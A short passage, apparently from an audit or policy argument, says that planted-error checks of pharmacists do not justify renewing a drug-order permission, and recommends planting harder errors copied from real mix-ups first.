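No reasonable choice of numbers would justify the permission to change records. The case for the limited permission for drug orders depends on a guess about how hard the planted errors were to catch. Planting more errors of the same kind would not show whether that guess is right, however many the pharmacists caught. The auditor should therefore plant the harder errors, copied from real mix-ups, before the board renews the drug-order permission.
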